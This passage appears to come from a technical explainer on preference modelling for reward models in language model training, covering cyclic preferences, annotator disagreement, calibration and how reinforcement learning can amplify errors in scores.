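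Circles can also come from combining the rankings of people who are individually consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Removing this circle as noise would discard a real disagreement among the annotators. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a single language model, whose choices may come from several consistent orderings.

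Some researchers have built models that can represent circles. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), the General Preference Model gives each completion a direction instead of a score. In the simplest version, with angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)\big).$$

If A, B and C point to 0°, 120° and 240°, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 70% probability. Like a standard reward model, the model needs to process each completion only once.

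To beat all three, a new answer D would need A, B and C to lie within the half-circle ahead of it, which is impossible when they are 120° apart. Huang, Li and colleagues proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) that extra dimensions don't fully solve this, because for any fixed number of dimensions some circle leaves no room for a clear winner. Their model adds an ordinary reward difference to the circular part. If D's reward is 2 points higher than the others', D beats each of them at least 73% of the time, while A, B and C still form a circle.

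There is little evidence that real preference data need models that allow circular preferences. The circles used to test the General Preference Model were artificial. They were built from UltraFeedback's ratings by switching the criterion from pair to pair, so that one answer might win on honesty and the next on helpfulness. Huang and colleagues report an improvement of 1.23% on RewardBench 2 with a small Gemma model. In most of that benchmark, a model has to pick the best of four completions, so the improvement does not show that people's preferences are circular.

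If preferences form a circle, no completion is best, and a policy can't just aim for the highest score. Several methods instead look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If three completions form a circle and each beats the next equally often, this policy would give each one a third of the time.

### Annotators who differ

A single score can hide disagreement even when preferences aren't circular. If 60% of annotators always prefer the short answer and 40% always prefer the long one, the short answer scores $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ higher. It would have the same lead if every annotator picked it 60% of the time. Best-of-N gives everyone the short answer in both cases, which suits the inconsistent annotators moderately well but always gives 40% of the divided group the answer they don't prefer.

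Triplets can't always reveal which situation applies. Suppose half of one population ranks the answers A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, while another population splits between B, A, C and C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations. Only a ranking of all three would show that B is everyone's second choice in one population and A in the other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that pairwise labels alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Fang and colleagues' more hopeful result for two groups relies on the extra assumption that each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model.

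Two separate peaks in the distribution over ratings described above could reflect a disagreement. But if the distribution were learned from triplets alone, the peaks would be weak evidence that the public is divided, because many distributions predict the same win rates. Recording which annotator gave each label is more direct, because it lets developers fit separate scores for people who judge differently.

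### Near-certain preferences and calibration

When preferences are very strong, small changes in them can greatly change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time. The model predicts an even contest between A and C. If A beat B 99.9% of the time instead, the model would predict that A beats C 91% of the time, so a change of 0.9 percentage points in one probability moves another by 41 points. If A and C each beat B 60% of the time, raising A's rate to 60.9% would move the prediction for A against C by only about 1 point.

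A few dozen comparisons can't distinguish a 99% preference from a 99.9% one, and preference datasets often have one label per pair. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that the Plackett–Luce model is also sensitive to such small differences, and confirms this sensitivity in language models trained with DPO. It recommends models that compare at least three items because they are less sensitive.

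Evidence that this improves training is limited. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had an AI model rank images of a simulated robot arm at work and trained reward models on the rankings. They trained Plackett–Luce models on groups of three, four or five images, and in each of three tasks at least one of these models did about as well as the other methods or better. This comparison favors Plackett–Luce because it picks the best of three group sizes after the results are known. The experiment also did not test near-certain preferences separately.

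Strong preferences are also the easiest to label, which is why cross-prompt pairs helped in the simulations. Pukdee and colleagues likewise found that larger gaps between scores made the correct order easier to learn. Pairs with a strong preference are therefore useful for learning which completion is better, but poor for learning how much better it is.

A reward model's probabilities are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that annotators prefer the first completion in 70% of the pairs where the model gives it a 70% chance. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of completions and the model's accuracy unchanged but turns a predicted 73% into 88%, so an accurate model can be badly overconfident. Calibration matters if a developer uses the probabilities, for example to send doubtful cases to a person.

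*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for pairs, for the top few items and for whole rankings. It proves that a model can be calibrated on every pair and still give wrong probabilities for complete rankings. It also measures the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, using Luce's rule to turn the scores of four completions into each one's probability of being best. More accurate models were usually better calibrated. The link between accuracy and calibration was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where one small error can make an answer entirely wrong. It is still unknown whether better calibration leads to better policies.

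### Where the likeness to search ends

A search engine ranks existing pages and shows the user a list. If the top result is poor, the user can move on to the second, and the discounts in DCG reflect how far down people are likely to read. A chatbot usually shows one answer, sampled from the policy. Users don't see the list of completions used in training, though the order of the seventh and eighth can still help the policy learn.

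The larger difference is what happens to errors in the scores. Any system that picks the highest-scoring item favors items it has overrated. Suppose that true quality and the error in the score are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 completions will have a score about 3.5 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 points above average. Search engines have this problem too, and some website owners write pages specifically to rank highly. But the ranking function can only reorder the pages in its collection.

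Training a policy with reinforcement learning changes the collection of completions being scored. The best policy weights completions by $e^{r/\beta}$. When $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a completion by 1.4 points, a gap that corresponds to an 80% preference, therefore multiplies its odds by $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. Text that the reference model would write once in a million samples could then become as common as an ordinary answer. Training moves toward this only gradually, and only if the policy samples such text along the way. Annotators are unlikely to have compared anything like it, so the triplets contain little information that would correct the score.

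The guarantees for learned scores have about the same limit. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, differences determine the gaps only between completions that the policy that generated the training data could have produced. To test how much coverage matters with real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, using test labels from another reward model. Their measure of coverage is high when the training pairs reveal the differences that matter on the test completions.

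| Training data | Average gap between scores | Coverage of the test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conversations | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low coverage gave the least accurate models, although their score gaps were larger than those in the Stanford data. Coverage wasn't the only influence, since UltraFeedback gave the most accurate model with less coverage but larger gaps than the Stanford data. The experiment can't precisely separate the effects of coverage and gap size because it used only four datasets, which also differ in subject and labeling.

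Search engine developers can measure coverage against a collection of pages that changes fairly slowly. In preference training, scores need to be accurate for the completions the policy will write next, which change with every policy update.
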